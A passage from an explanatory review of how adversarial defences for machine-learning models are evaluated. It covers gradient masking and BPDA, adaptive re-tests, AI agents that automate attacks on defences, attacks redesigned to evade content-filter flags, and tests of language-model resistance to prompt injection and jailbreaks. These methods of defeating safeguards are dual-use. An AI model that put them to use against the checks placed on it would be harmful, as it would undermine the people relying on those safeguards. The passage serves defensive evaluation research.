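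ATLAS also shows that using information from earlier LiDAR frames can help a detector find erased vehicles but make it more likely to accept false ones. PTT, which combines 32 successive frames, missed erased vehicles 50% of the time in the widest sector tested, compared with 77% for the single-frame CenterPoint. But in the hardest setting with a stationary false vehicle, PTT accepted it 50% of the time, compared with 32% for CenterPoint. When Zhang and colleagues added a memory module to another detector, successful erasures in the widest sector fell from 87% to 82%, but successful insertions in one setting rose from 24% to 30%. These attacks were simulated, and the team has not yet checked the rankings with real lasers.

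One defence is to check whether the sensors agree. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) uses this idea for action recognition, object detection and sentiment analysis, and claims better robustness without loss of performance on clean inputs. It assumes that the attacker controls only one source. A consistency check would not detect Cao and colleagues' cone, because the camera and the LiDAR would both show a clear road.

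### Comparing scores across senses

Word error rate, HOTA and mAP have different scales, and lower is better only for word error rate. DFOM puts all three on one scale. It gives the following results for the compression defences in these tests.

| Test | Metric | No attack | Attack | Attack and defence | DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, untargeted PGD at 20 dB | Word error rate | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.53 | −0.19 |
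| Speech, reversed meaning at 40 dB | Contradiction rate | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| One pedestrian, test videos | Mean IoU | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Several pedestrians, Robust DPatch | HOTA | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.34 | −2.00 |
| Street objects, colour and depth | mAP | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Radar and optical classification | Accuracy | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The average DFOM is −0.26, which suggests that compression is harmful overall. Without the multi-pedestrian test it is 0.09, which suggests that compression helps slightly. That test dominates the average because its attack was weak, so DFOM divides by a loss of only 0.07. Replacing the 40 dB contradiction test with the 20 dB one would also lower the contradiction DFOM from 0.40 to 0.02. The average therefore depends mostly on which tests are included. DIBD is no better for this purpose, since it can rank a harmful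 speech defence above a helpful one.

Any average across sensors would need weights, because recovering half of the lost accuracy in a transcript is not worth the same as recovering half of the missed pedestrians, and an attack at 20 dB has no equivalent in patch area. DARPA implicitly accepted this when it set different DIBD targets for images and for sound and video. A buyer can avoid choosing weights by requiring a minimum result for each sensor and rejecting any system that fails one of them.

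Comparison is easier when the tester measures what the whole system is supposed to do. Cao and colleagues counted collisions, and *PASA-KV* counted completed tasks for models that act on what they see. Either measure would work the same way whichever sensor the attacker chose. The approach also suits language models that accept speech, images and video as well as text. Their answers are free text, so a tester could put the same request through each input and report for each one how often the attacker succeeds and how often the defence spoils an ordinary request. An average over the inputs would also be misleading, because an attacker can choose the weakest one.

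## Re-tests by attackers who know the defence

The developers of a defence usually choose the attacks used to test it. In a re-test, other researchers study the published defence, design an attack for it and report the new accuracy. They keep to the original paper's threat model, including its attack budget, so a lower accuracy contradicts the original claim. If their attack fails, that does not prove the defence is robust.

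Two series of re-tests, from 2018 and 2020, covered 22 defences from leading machine-learning conferences and weakened 20 of them.

### How a defence can hide its gradients

PGD needs a gradient that shows which way to change each pixel. A defence can make this gradient useless while leaving the model just as easy to fool, an effect known as gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that the defence's design makes inevitable.

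Suppose a model labels an image "stop sign" if one pixel's value is below 105. The original value is 100, and the attacker may change it by up to 8. With no defence, PGD in steps of 2 raises the value to 102, 104 and then 106, and the model mislabels the image.

If a defence rounds the value to the nearest 10 before it reaches the model, small changes around 100 all round back to 100, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero. PGD starting at 100 never moves, and the tester records a perfect score. But 106 rounds to 110, which still causes the error. The attacker can reach the same harmful values as before, and a random guess within the budget finds one about 19% of the time.

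Athalye and colleagues get around this with a method called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker keeps the defence in place when computing the model's answer, but replaces it with something smoother when computing the gradient. If the defence $g$ changes the image only slightly, so that $g(x) \approx x$, the attacker can simply leave it out of the gradient calculation:

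$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Here $f$ is the model. In the example, the attacker gets the undefended model's gradient and reaches 106 in three steps. The approximation is inexact, so the attack may need more steps than usual.

Random defences also hide the gradient, because it changes with each run. The attacker can average it over many runs using expectation over transformation, the method that also makes printed patches robust to changes of view. Some defences run a network many times in succession, which can make the gradient vanish or grow enormously. The attacker can then rewrite the problem in terms of other variables to avoid computing the gradient through every repetition.

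### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues re-tested the nine defences at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially. The table shows accuracy under attack for the defences for which Athalye and colleagues give both the original claim and a new result.

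| Defence | What it does | Original claim | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Adds training on attacked images | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Compress the image or rebuild it from clean pieces, among other methods | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
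| PixelDefend | Uses an image generator to remove the attacker's changes | 46% | 9% |

The developers of random resizing had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues defeated the defence by averaging over its random changes, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. Defense-GAN, which also uses an image generator, was the partial exception, as the attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time, on simple pictures of handwritten digits.

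Athalye and colleagues could not lower the published figures for two defences, both forms of adversarial training. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues, which was 47% accurate in the re-test. The developers of the other had reported only about 16% accuracy, at half the usual perturbation budget, because they had already tested it with a strong attack.

Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the adversarial training less effective. The combined defence had an accuracy of 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone. The developers had trained the model against an attack that was ineffective against the encoding, so the model never learned to resist a strong attack.

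*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of weak defences, including several attack detectors used together, and found that they were not significantly more resilient than the individual defences. Attacks designed for one defence often worked on others.

### Thirteen more defences

After 2018, developers began to test their defences more seriously. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to nearly all. The team re-tested 13 defences from three leading conferences. All 13 failed, and most added no robustness.

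Many of the original tests reused an adaptive attack that broke some earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one. Others maximised a loss that did not track the attacker's success, so an attack could have failed even if it found the maximum. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, often targeting only the one or two components of a defence that mattered.

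Several defences try to detect manipulated images. An attacker can choose an ordinary image from another class and alter the original until the network's internal representations of the two images are almost the same. A detector that relies on these representations is then unlikely to flag the altered image.

How far these results apply to other defences depends partly on how the defences were chosen. The 2018 series covered every defence at one conference that met its criteria. In the 2020 series, Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so these are not a random sample, but the team published the result for every defence it had initially selected. A small group of researchers did most of this work, and Nicholas Carlini took part in both series. However, both teams released their code, so others can check the results. The developers of 12 of the 13 defences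 in the 2020 series also acknowledged that the attacks worked.

Both series tested defences against small changes to digital images, apart from one audio defence in 2020, and neither covered printed patches. The attackers also had white-box access, so *Beware the Black-Box* treats it as an open question whether defences that fail in white-box tests could still be useful against weaker attackers.

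### Checks that expose a weak attack

A tester can often tell that an attack is not working properly without knowing how to improve it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a checklist that includes these comparisons:

| What should happen | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Many small steps do more damage than one large step | The search is getting stuck |
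| White-box attacks beat black-box and transfer attacks | The gradients are misleading |
| Random noise succeeds less often than a gradient-based attack | The gradients are misleading |
| A larger budget increases success, eventually to 100% | The attack is not using its budget well |
| Doubling the number of steps makes no difference | If success rises, the attack stopped too early |
| The attack works on a similar model with no defence | The attack may contain a mistake |

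Thermometer encoding had failed one of these checks in its developers' own paper. Adversarial images transferred from another model reduced its accuracy to 67%, but the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, reduced it only to 80%.

Some of Armory's baseline results look doubtful by the same standard. In the speech tests, untargeted PGD gave a word error rate of 0.46 at both 20 and 30 decibels, although the 20-decibel attack has ten times the power. PGD with a random target phrase gave an error rate above 1 at both levels. An attacker who only wants to cause errors could use a random target phrase too, so 0.46 probably understates the error rate they could achieve. However, the two sets of runs may have used different settings.

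Carlini and colleagues also recommend taking the worst result across attacks for each image. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images, the model's accuracy is 50% against each, but an attacker who can choose between them fools it on every image. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which scores models this way.

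The tester should also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Developers may keep a small secret, much as cryptographers publish a method but keep the key secret. The secret must be easy to replace, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. New random numbers drawn for each image meet these conditions, but a fixed random number added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.

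Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every item on the checklist and that some of the strongest defences do not pass them all. A later revision of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) shows how the checklist can become a formality. Its entry for a precise threat model mainly lists components the defence lacks, such as a detector, and omits the attacker's goal and budget. Other entries are more useful, such as a list of five kinds of attack, including one designed for that defence.

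### Fixed attack libraries and Armory's missing results

The attacks in a library predate any new defence, and Carlini and colleagues consider it insufficient to run even the best of them with default settings.

The 2020 re-tests broke all 13 defences with known techniques, which suggests that GARD's restriction to published attacks doesn't necessarily make a test weak. DARPA's rule doesn't make clear whether a tester may write a new loss function for each defence, which is the important question.

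Software can also prevent a proper test. Armory has no result for JPEG compression against Adversarial Patch on its colour-only street detector, only because the JPEG code is not fully differentiable. An attacker doesn't have to use the same code. Athalye and colleagues had already defeated JPEG compression on an image classifier in 2018 by leaving it out of the gradient calculation.

In the results Armory has for this detector, JPEG compression lowered mAP on the 20 test images from 0.79 to 0.74 without an attack and from 0.72 to 0.64 under the weaker Robust DPatch attack. Averaging only the available scores would leave out the strongest attack, so a ranking based on that average could favour a defence simply because it is hard to differentiate.

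An evaluator who finds such a gap can do the following:

1. Mark the combination as untested, and don't calculate an overall score without it.
2. Take the patches computed for the undefended detector, apply the defence to the patched images and measure mAP. This requires no new gradients.
3. Compute new patches with the defence in place, using BPDA for the gradient.
4. Try an attack that uses no gradients, to check whether BPDA is missing something.
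5. Report the lowest mAP as an upper limit on the defence's robustness.

The same steps would help with DIFFender and the other patch defences whose gradients Zheng and colleagues found hard to attack.

### Whether AI agents can do the work

Re-tests take a lot of expert time, much of it spent getting the defence to run. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as attacking them. For *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues collected 211 defence papers with public code, but could run the code for only 46 within a few hours of work on each. The usual obstacles were outdated software and missing instructions, so a failure to run is not evidence for or against the defence.

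*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether an AI agent (a language model that can write and run programs by itself) can do the attacker's work. The agent receives a description of an image defence and its code, and must write a program that produces images that fool the defence. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified, easier-to-analyse ones from an online course.

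The scores in the conference version of July 2025 appear to be the newest available:

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models differed by only one defence out of 24 on the exercises, but on the research code the newer model broke more than twice as many defences as the older one. A test using only the exercises would have missed most of the improvement and greatly overstated how well agents cope with real code.

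Published attacks on some of the defences may have been in the models' training data. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this inflated the scores much, because in their earlier tests even giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results. They also caution that breaking a benchmark implementation does not prove that the defence itself fails, since they may have used poor settings or a simplified version.

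The 2025 scores for *AutoAdvExBench* probably understate what current agents could do, because agents have since done well on related tasks. In *ExploitGym* (2026), the best agent turned 157 software vulnerabilities into working attacks, with a limit of two hours each and standard protections switched off. Turning the protections on reduced success substantially but did not eliminate it. In *Claudini* (2026), an agent developed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, mainly by recombining ideas from them.

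Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They meant that no single strategy works on every defence, which is still a good argument against relying on a fixed library of attacks. But an agent can read about a defence and choose a strategy for it. *ARMOR* (Lee, Korgialas and colleagues, 2026) automates less, using language models to tune and blend three known attacks for each image. This adapts the attack to the image but does not involve studying a new defence for weaknesses.

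### What happens to the low-skill attacker

Testers sometimes justify a fixed attack by assuming that most attackers lack expertise. For example, a vandal might print a patch from a public library but not know how to redesign it to beat a particular car's defence. If an agent can redesign the patch cheaply, the vandal no longer needs that expertise, and a test with the original patch is weak evidence of the risk the vandal poses.

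Attackers need access and a motive as well as expertise. The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* had a description of each defence and its code, while a car maker's detector is usually secret. An agent also can't give an attacker physical access to a road sign or a reason to attack. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that people may have little financial reason to attack self-driving cars. A scenario should therefore specify skill separately from access and budget. A sensible default would be to assume high skill and to limit access only where evidence supports the limit.

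Evaluators can use the same agents. A developer could have one attack every new version of a defence before release, and could easily check whether the attack worked by running the model on the altered images. But an agent's failure would be weak evidence of robustness. The best combination in *AutoAdvExBench* failed to break 63% of the research defences, and the experts' record suggests that many of those could also be broken.

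### Whether evaluation is becoming harder

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the field is moving from problems it could measure to problems it cannot. In the classic image test, the attacker can change pixels only within a fixed limit, and the model's accuracy shows whether the attack worked. Even this problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. Language models have no comparable limit on their inputs, and people disagree about what counts as a harmful answer.

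Testers often use another language model to judge the answers, but the judge can be wrong or open to attack itself. A defence that resembles the judge may score well only because both make the same mistakes. Companies change their models without notice, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a test. Poisoning tests can require training runs that cost millions of dollars.

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that the problems only look harder because researchers have moved from artificial problems to real security. They accept that this may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't make the results easier to measure. Another is that several imperfect safeguards together may reduce the risk enough. They agree that such systems have protected users, but point out that complex and secret systems are difficult for outsiders to test.

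A third objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that this may be true of typical attacks, but there has been little progress against the worst ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that stronger adaptive attacks get past language-model defences too. But the research organisation FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the estimated cost of defeating leading models' safeguards varies more than a hundredfold.

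Evaluators can compare models by how much it costs to attack them successfully, even when no model is completely secure. This partly answers the claim that progress can't be tracked, but each estimate is only an upper limit on that cost, because a better attack could be cheaper.

Rando and colleagues recommend that scientific work focus on narrow, formally defined problems. The rise in CIFAR-10 scores since 2017 supports this advice, because the rise is visible only when the attack budget stays the same. Researchers working on patches or language models can make similar comparisons only if they agree on what the attacker may do and what counts as success.

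## Experiments that vary the attacker's and defender's resources

A test at a single attack budget gives little evidence of how a defence would perform against an attacker with more time, money or access. Testers can instead raise one resource in steps, keep everything else fixed, and plot the attack success rate at each step. The resource may be queries, computation, time, money, training data or inside knowledge. The curve shows where the defence begins to fail, and readers can look up the success rate at the budget of the attacker they worry about. A curve also keeps damage, time and cost separate instead of merging them into one number, as SABER's score does.

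### How two defences can swap rank

Suppose a tester attacks two defences with increasing numbers of queries and gets these invented success rates:

| Queries allowed | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 30% |
| 100,000 | 95% | 40% |

A tester would choose defence A if the test stopped at 1,000 queries and defence B if it stopped at 10,000. Defence A might hide the model's confidence scores, which slows the attacker's search without making the model harder to fool. Defence B might be adversarial training, which an attacker can't defeat just by making more queries. Averaging the four rows gives 42% for A and 29% for B, so the average favours B even though A is the better choice for a service that blocks every account after 1,000 queries.

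With real attacks, too, the query limit determines which one is the harder test of a defence. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) compared attacks that see only a model's final label. RayS quickly finds fairly small changes that fool the model, but then stops improving. HopSkipJump is slower but finds smaller changes if it has enough queries.

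### A curve from Armory's speech tests

Armory has results at different iteration counts for Imperceptible ASR, an attack designed to make a speech recogniser output a chosen phrase while keeping the change to the audio hard to hear. On 320 clips, the word error rate was 0.63 after 100 iterations, 0.20 after 200 and 0.11 after 400.

These figures make sense only if the error rate compares the transcript with the attacker's phrase, so that a lower figure means a more successful attack. Armory does not state this outright, but its notes identify some targeted attacks that were scored against the true sentence, and this attack is not among them. The figures also support this reading, because the recogniser's error rate on clean speech is 0.10. If 0.11 were measured against the true sentence, 400 iterations would have had almost no effect, and the attack would have become weaker the longer it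 ran.

On this reading, a tester who stopped at 100 iterations would have seen the recogniser get more than half of the attacker's words wrong and might have concluded that it was fairly robust. At 400 iterations, the recogniser transcribes the attacker's phrase about as accurately as it transcribes ordinary speech. Doubling the iterations from 100 to 200 lowers the error rate by 0.43, but doubling them again to 400 lowers it by only 0.09, so a third doubling could not lower it much further.

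Armory has no results for this attack with MP3 compression, because the attack's software is incompatible with the defence's. The curve therefore shows how much effort it takes to fool the undefended recogniser, but not how much a defence would add to that effort.

### The FAIL model

Knowledge is harder to put on a scale than iterations. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, divide the attacker's position into four parts, each of which a tester can vary separately:

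- Features: which of the model's inputs the attacker knows about. A malware detector might use a secret reputation score, for example.
- Algorithm: how much the attacker knows about the model's design and training method.
- Instances: how much of the training data the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

Suciu and colleagues first applied the model to an evasion attack on a handwritten-digit recogniser. In each experiment, the attacker built a substitute model from limited knowledge and used it to prepare 100 attacks. The table shows selected results.

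| Attacker's limitation | Success on the attacker's own model | Success on the real model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Does not know 32% of the pixels | 67% | 3% |
| Does not know 62% of the pixels | 86% | 7% |
| Uses a network with one layer too few | 99% | 10% |
| Uses a network with too few neurons | 82% | 20% |
| Has only 70% of the training images | 93% | 18% |
| Can change only 18% of the image | 80% | 4% |
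| Can change only 41% of the image | 80% | 34% |
| Can change only 62% of the image | 80% | 80% |

Each gap in the attacker's knowledge made the attacks much less successful on the real model. The attacker could not have noticed, because the attacks still worked on the substitute. These figures apply to an attacker who gets one attempt, since one who can query the real model would discover the failures and try again.

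A poisoning attack on an Android malware detector gave a similar result. It succeeded in 50% of cases when the attacker had full knowledge, 12% when the attacker knew 60% of the features, and 3% when the attacker knew 20%. Not knowing the learning algorithm or its settings reduced success less, to 33% and 35% respectively. Suciu and colleagues suggest that keeping some features secret, or drawing them from more sources than one attacker can influence, may be a useful defence.

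Poisoning an image classifier still worked when the attacker was limited, unlike in the other two tests, where success collapsed. It succeeded against 70% of targets with full knowledge and between 62% and 78% under every limitation. The highest figure came from an attacker who could change only part of each image, perhaps because the smaller changes made the poison less conspicuous. With 100 targets, that eight-point difference could easily be chance. Less knowledge usually weakens an attack, but a tester has to check this for each scenario. If a less informed attacker does better, the attack with full knowledge was too weak to count as a worst case.

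### Comparing attacks on equal terms

A curve also depends on which conditions the tester holds equal. In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and re-ran some of the comparisons between them.

Researchers usually give transfer attacks the same number of iterations, although one attack's iterations can take far longer than another's. With equal iterations, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM, but it runs almost twice as fast and did better when Suya and colleagues gave both attacks the same time. MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% at the usual setting to nearly 80% with enough iterations, so a defence tested at the usual setting would have looked far stronger than it was.

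More iterations do not always make an attack more successful. Against one adversarially trained model, a transfer attack's success peaked after about ten iterations and then declined, even though the attack kept improving on the attacker's own models. Reporting the peak slightly overstates what an attacker could achieve without feedback from the target, because such an attacker, unlike the tester, would not know when to stop.

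Unequal knowledge also distorts comparisons between attacks. The ODS-RGF attack, which uses four substitute models, had appeared to beat the older Square Attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four models by first trying adversarial images made with those models, then running its query-based search only where those images failed.

| Attack | Substitute models | Success | Average queries |
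|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack with transfer | Four | 100% | 117 |

An attacker's success also depends on how much detail the model returns. With 10,000 queries, the best attack that saw only the final label succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that saw the confidence score for every class almost always succeeded. Many commercial services return something in between, such as scores for the few most likely labels, and Suya and colleagues found only one published attack designed for that case. They built a better one, but for most query budgets it still did worse than an attack that ignored the scores. A low success rate in this setting may therefore be due more to a lack of research than to a strong defence.

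### Queries that raise alarms

Counting queries treats them all as equally expensive. For a filter that blocks banned images, this is unrealistic. A harmless upload costs the attacker almost nothing, but an upload that the filter flags may lead to a suspended account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore separate the two costs:

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

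Here $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number flagged by the filter, $c_0$ is the basic cost of a query, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flagged one. In their tests of existing attacks on an image classifier, the class the attacker wanted to escape stood in for banned content, and the filter would have flagged between 50% and 84% of the queries.

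The researchers then redesigned several attacks to raise fewer alarms and tried one on a commercial image filter, using 200 images. The table shows the median number of queries needed for a change of a given size.

| Version of RayS | All queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| Redesigned | 311 | 79 | 12 |

The last column is an estimate, since the filter's owner did not suspend anyone. It assumes that an account lasts for seven violations, based on Meta's published policy. The redesigned attack makes 86 more queries but avoids 93 flags. It is therefore worse when judged by total queries, but cheaper under the cost formula once the extra cost of a flag is about equal to the basic cost of a query.

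For another attack, HopSkipJump, the better version depends on how much worse a flagged query is for the attacker than an unflagged one. In a test with an $L_2$ budget, the redesigned version reduced flagged queries by about a third but made over 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. The published medians imply that the redesign is better only if one flagged query is as bad for the attacker as more than about 3,300 unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the rules of two social networks that the true figure is between 1,000 and 10,000, so either version could be better. They sensibly recommend reporting both counts, so that readers can apply their own weights.

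*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) argues that the earlier work still paid too little attention to unflagged queries. Each one burdens the attacker less than a flagged query, but some of the redesigned attacks made millions of them for every hundred flagged ones, and at that scale the total burden becomes large. The paper proposes attacks that keep the combined burden of both kinds low.

Testers can use the same count to score a defence. If an attacker needs 80 flagged queries and the operator suspends accounts after seven, the monitoring adds an obstacle that a test of the model alone would miss. But the test has to include attacks designed to avoid flags, because the redesigned RayS more than halved the number of flags.

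### What the defender spends

DARPA criticised existing attacks for often assuming unlimited resources. GARD was also meant to measure the resources that a defence requires. These are of several kinds, and a defence may need little of one but a lot of another.

Training takes the largest share of computation for some defences. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps needs seven extra forward and backward passes for each training image, so it takes about eight times the computation of ordinary training. Using more computation gives more protection. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a model with about a billion parameters, trained adversarially on about five billion examples. Under AutoAttack with changes of up to 4/255, it classified 71% of ImageNet photographs correctly, at least 10 percentage points more than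 earlier models.

Some defences are impractical to test because they require too much computation or data that the testers lack. One poisoning filter, called RONI, measures how much each training example harms a model trained with it. For their image classifier, Suciu and colleagues would have had to train more than 50,000 models for each setting of the filter, so they did not run it. They could not run another filter because it requires the arrival time of each example, and their images had no reliable dates.

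Some defences also use extra time and energy on every input. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves about 33 milliseconds to process each one. Suppose a detector takes 10 milliseconds on a 50-watt processor and a defence adds another 20. The system still keeps up with the camera, but the energy per picture rises from 0.5 to 1.5 joules. A report on speed alone would omit this increase, which could matter a great deal to a small drone.

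The defender's staff time is easy to overlook. If an attack detector raises false alarms on 0.1% of a million daily requests, and an employee needs five minutes to check each one, the checks take 83 hours a day. Lowering the alarm rate to suit the existing staff would make the detector miss more attacks. A useful defence curve therefore holds the attack budget fixed and shows how the attacker's success rate falls as the defender uses more of one resource, such as staff time.

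### Giving a language model more time to reason

Zaremba and colleagues, at OpenAI, varied both sides' resources in one experiment. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, two models from 2024 that work through a problem in writing before they answer. The defender's resource was the amount of computation spent on this reasoning. The attacker's resource depended on the attack and could be, for example, the length of the hostile text, the number of attempts, or the number of optimisation steps. Plotting attack success against both resources shows how much more reasoning the defender needs when the attacker works harder.

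Most of the tasks had a clear right answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, in which the attacker tried to make it answer "42" or add one to the correct answer. In another, the model answered a question from a web page containing hostile instructions. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, though the models had not been trained against these particular attacks. In some cases the rate rose before it fell, perhaps because a model with very little time to reason could not follow the attacker's instructions.

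More reasoning did not help when an automated attacker tried to obtain information related to harmful requests. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the task, because the attacker could rephrase a request until answering it no longer clearly broke the rules, and the grader might still count the answer as harmful. Their explanation is plausible, but real safety rules are often ambiguous too, so this exception may matter more in practice than the arithmetic results. Extra reasoning also offered limited protection against a white-box attacker with enough control over the model's internal representation of the text.

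The tests with repeated attempts could exaggerate the benefit of more reasoning, because the plots show the defender's total computation over a series of attempts that ends when an attack first succeeds. An attack that succeeds early is therefore plotted at low computation, whether or not more reasoning would have prevented it.

A test with 40 human attackers avoided this problem because the testers assigned the level of reasoning and did not tell the attackers which level they faced. The attackers looked for 20 successful prompts at each level. The testers then tried those prompts on the other levels.

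| Reasoning level | Success of prompts from other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

Attackers needed roughly twice as many attempts per success at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, but the three middle levels were about equal. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with 25 attempts would succeed 91% of the time at the lowest level and 68% at the highest. With 100 attempts, the attacker would succeed 99% of the time even at the highest level, so the extra reasoning delayed these attackers but would not have stopped a persistent one.

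An attacker pays only for attacks, while a defender who sets a higher reasoning level pays for it on every request. At one extra cent per request, a service with a million requests a day would spend $10,000 a day to make each successful attack take about 12 more attempts. However, longer reasoning also improves ordinary answers, so the operator may want it anyway. Zaremba and colleagues showed that an attacker could make a model reason less, mainly with o1-mini, but noted that an operator can watch for unusually short reasoning.

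Making models bigger has been a less dependable defence. A 2024 study by Howe and colleagues, cited by Zaremba and colleagues, found that without special training, larger language models were modestly but not reliably more robust on most tasks.

Later work limits the OpenAI result further. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, but makes them less robust under a threat model in which the attacker can see the reasoning. Longer reasoning has more chances to include something harmful. If each step had a 0.1% chance of revealing something harmful, the chance of this happening at least once would be 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000.

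*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning improves robustness more in models that are already robust. The paper suggests this is because reasoning helps most when the attacked input resembles something in the training data. If so, some adversarial training beforehand would make reasoning more effective, and a tester who varies only the training or only the reasoning would miss this interaction.

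### Which attacker to test

Many researchers think the only safe assumption is that the attacker has full knowledge and ample computation. Athalye and colleagues wrote that it is "not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially". Computation gets cheaper, secrets leak, and many defences that resisted weak attacks in their developers' tests failed completely in re-tests. A defence that withstands the strongest attacker will also withstand weaker ones with the same attack budget, but the reverse does not follow.

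Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that this standard misrepresents the actual risk and holds back useful defences. Their main example is a published attack on a system that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker was a doctor or nurse with full knowledge of the detection model, which staff outside the IT department would be unlikely to have. Even in the version with limited knowledge, the attacker knew of about 30% of a week's accesses, or nearly 25,000. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140 from their own work. Observing colleagues could reveal more, but hardly enough to close the gap.

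Eykholt and colleagues also point out that a model is only one part of a system. All 31 evasion defences in the ART library either filter the inputs or change the model. None monitors for the suspicious queries an attacker makes while preparing an attack, although simple monitoring can stop some existing attacks. A researcher who assumes that the attacker has a copy of the model has no reason to study such monitoring, because an attacker with a copy doesn't need to query the real system.

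*RobustBlack* (2024) gives this view some experimental support, reporting that simple adversarial training is enough to stop most of the leading black-box attacks. A developer who looked only at white-box results could underestimate how much this training protects a model that stays secret. But black-box attacks may improve, and AI agents are making them easier to adapt to a particular defence.

If defences are tested against attackers with different levels of resources and one does better at every level, a buyer can choose it without deciding which attacker is realistic. If a defence does well only while the attacker lacks the model's parameters, the difference between its results against attackers with and without them shows how much protection the operator would lose if they leaked. A test of monitoring must penalise the attacker's queries, because a white-box test cannot measure the effect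 of monitoring.

When the ranking of the defences changes between levels, the results can still show what the choice depends on. Suppose that, in the invented example, an attacker with full knowledge succeeds against defence A every time and against defence B 45% of the time, while an attacker limited to 1,000 queries succeeds 10% and 25% of the time. Defence A then stops more attacks overall as long as fewer than about 21% of them come from attackers with full knowledge. The experiment cannot measure the actual share, and although evidence from working systems might, the share could change suddenly if someone published the model's parameters.

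## What can be proved about a defence

A test covers only the attacks tried, whereas a certificate proves that a model's answer for a particular input withstands every attack within a stated budget. Tests therefore give an upper bound on a defence's robustness, and certificates give a lower bound. If the best known attack within a budget leaves a model 70% accurate, and certificates cover correct answers on 40% of the test images, the model's accuracy against the strongest possible attack within that budget is between 40% and 70%.

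An exact certification method decides for every image whether a harmful change exists. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) report in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that such methods had not scaled beyond moderate-sized networks. Practical methods are conservative, so they may fail to certify an image even when no attack on it exists.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoid analysing the network at all. They treat the classifier as a black box and build a new, "smoothed" classifier around it:

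1. Add noise. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Vote. Run the original classifier on each copy. The most common label is the smoothed classifier's answer.
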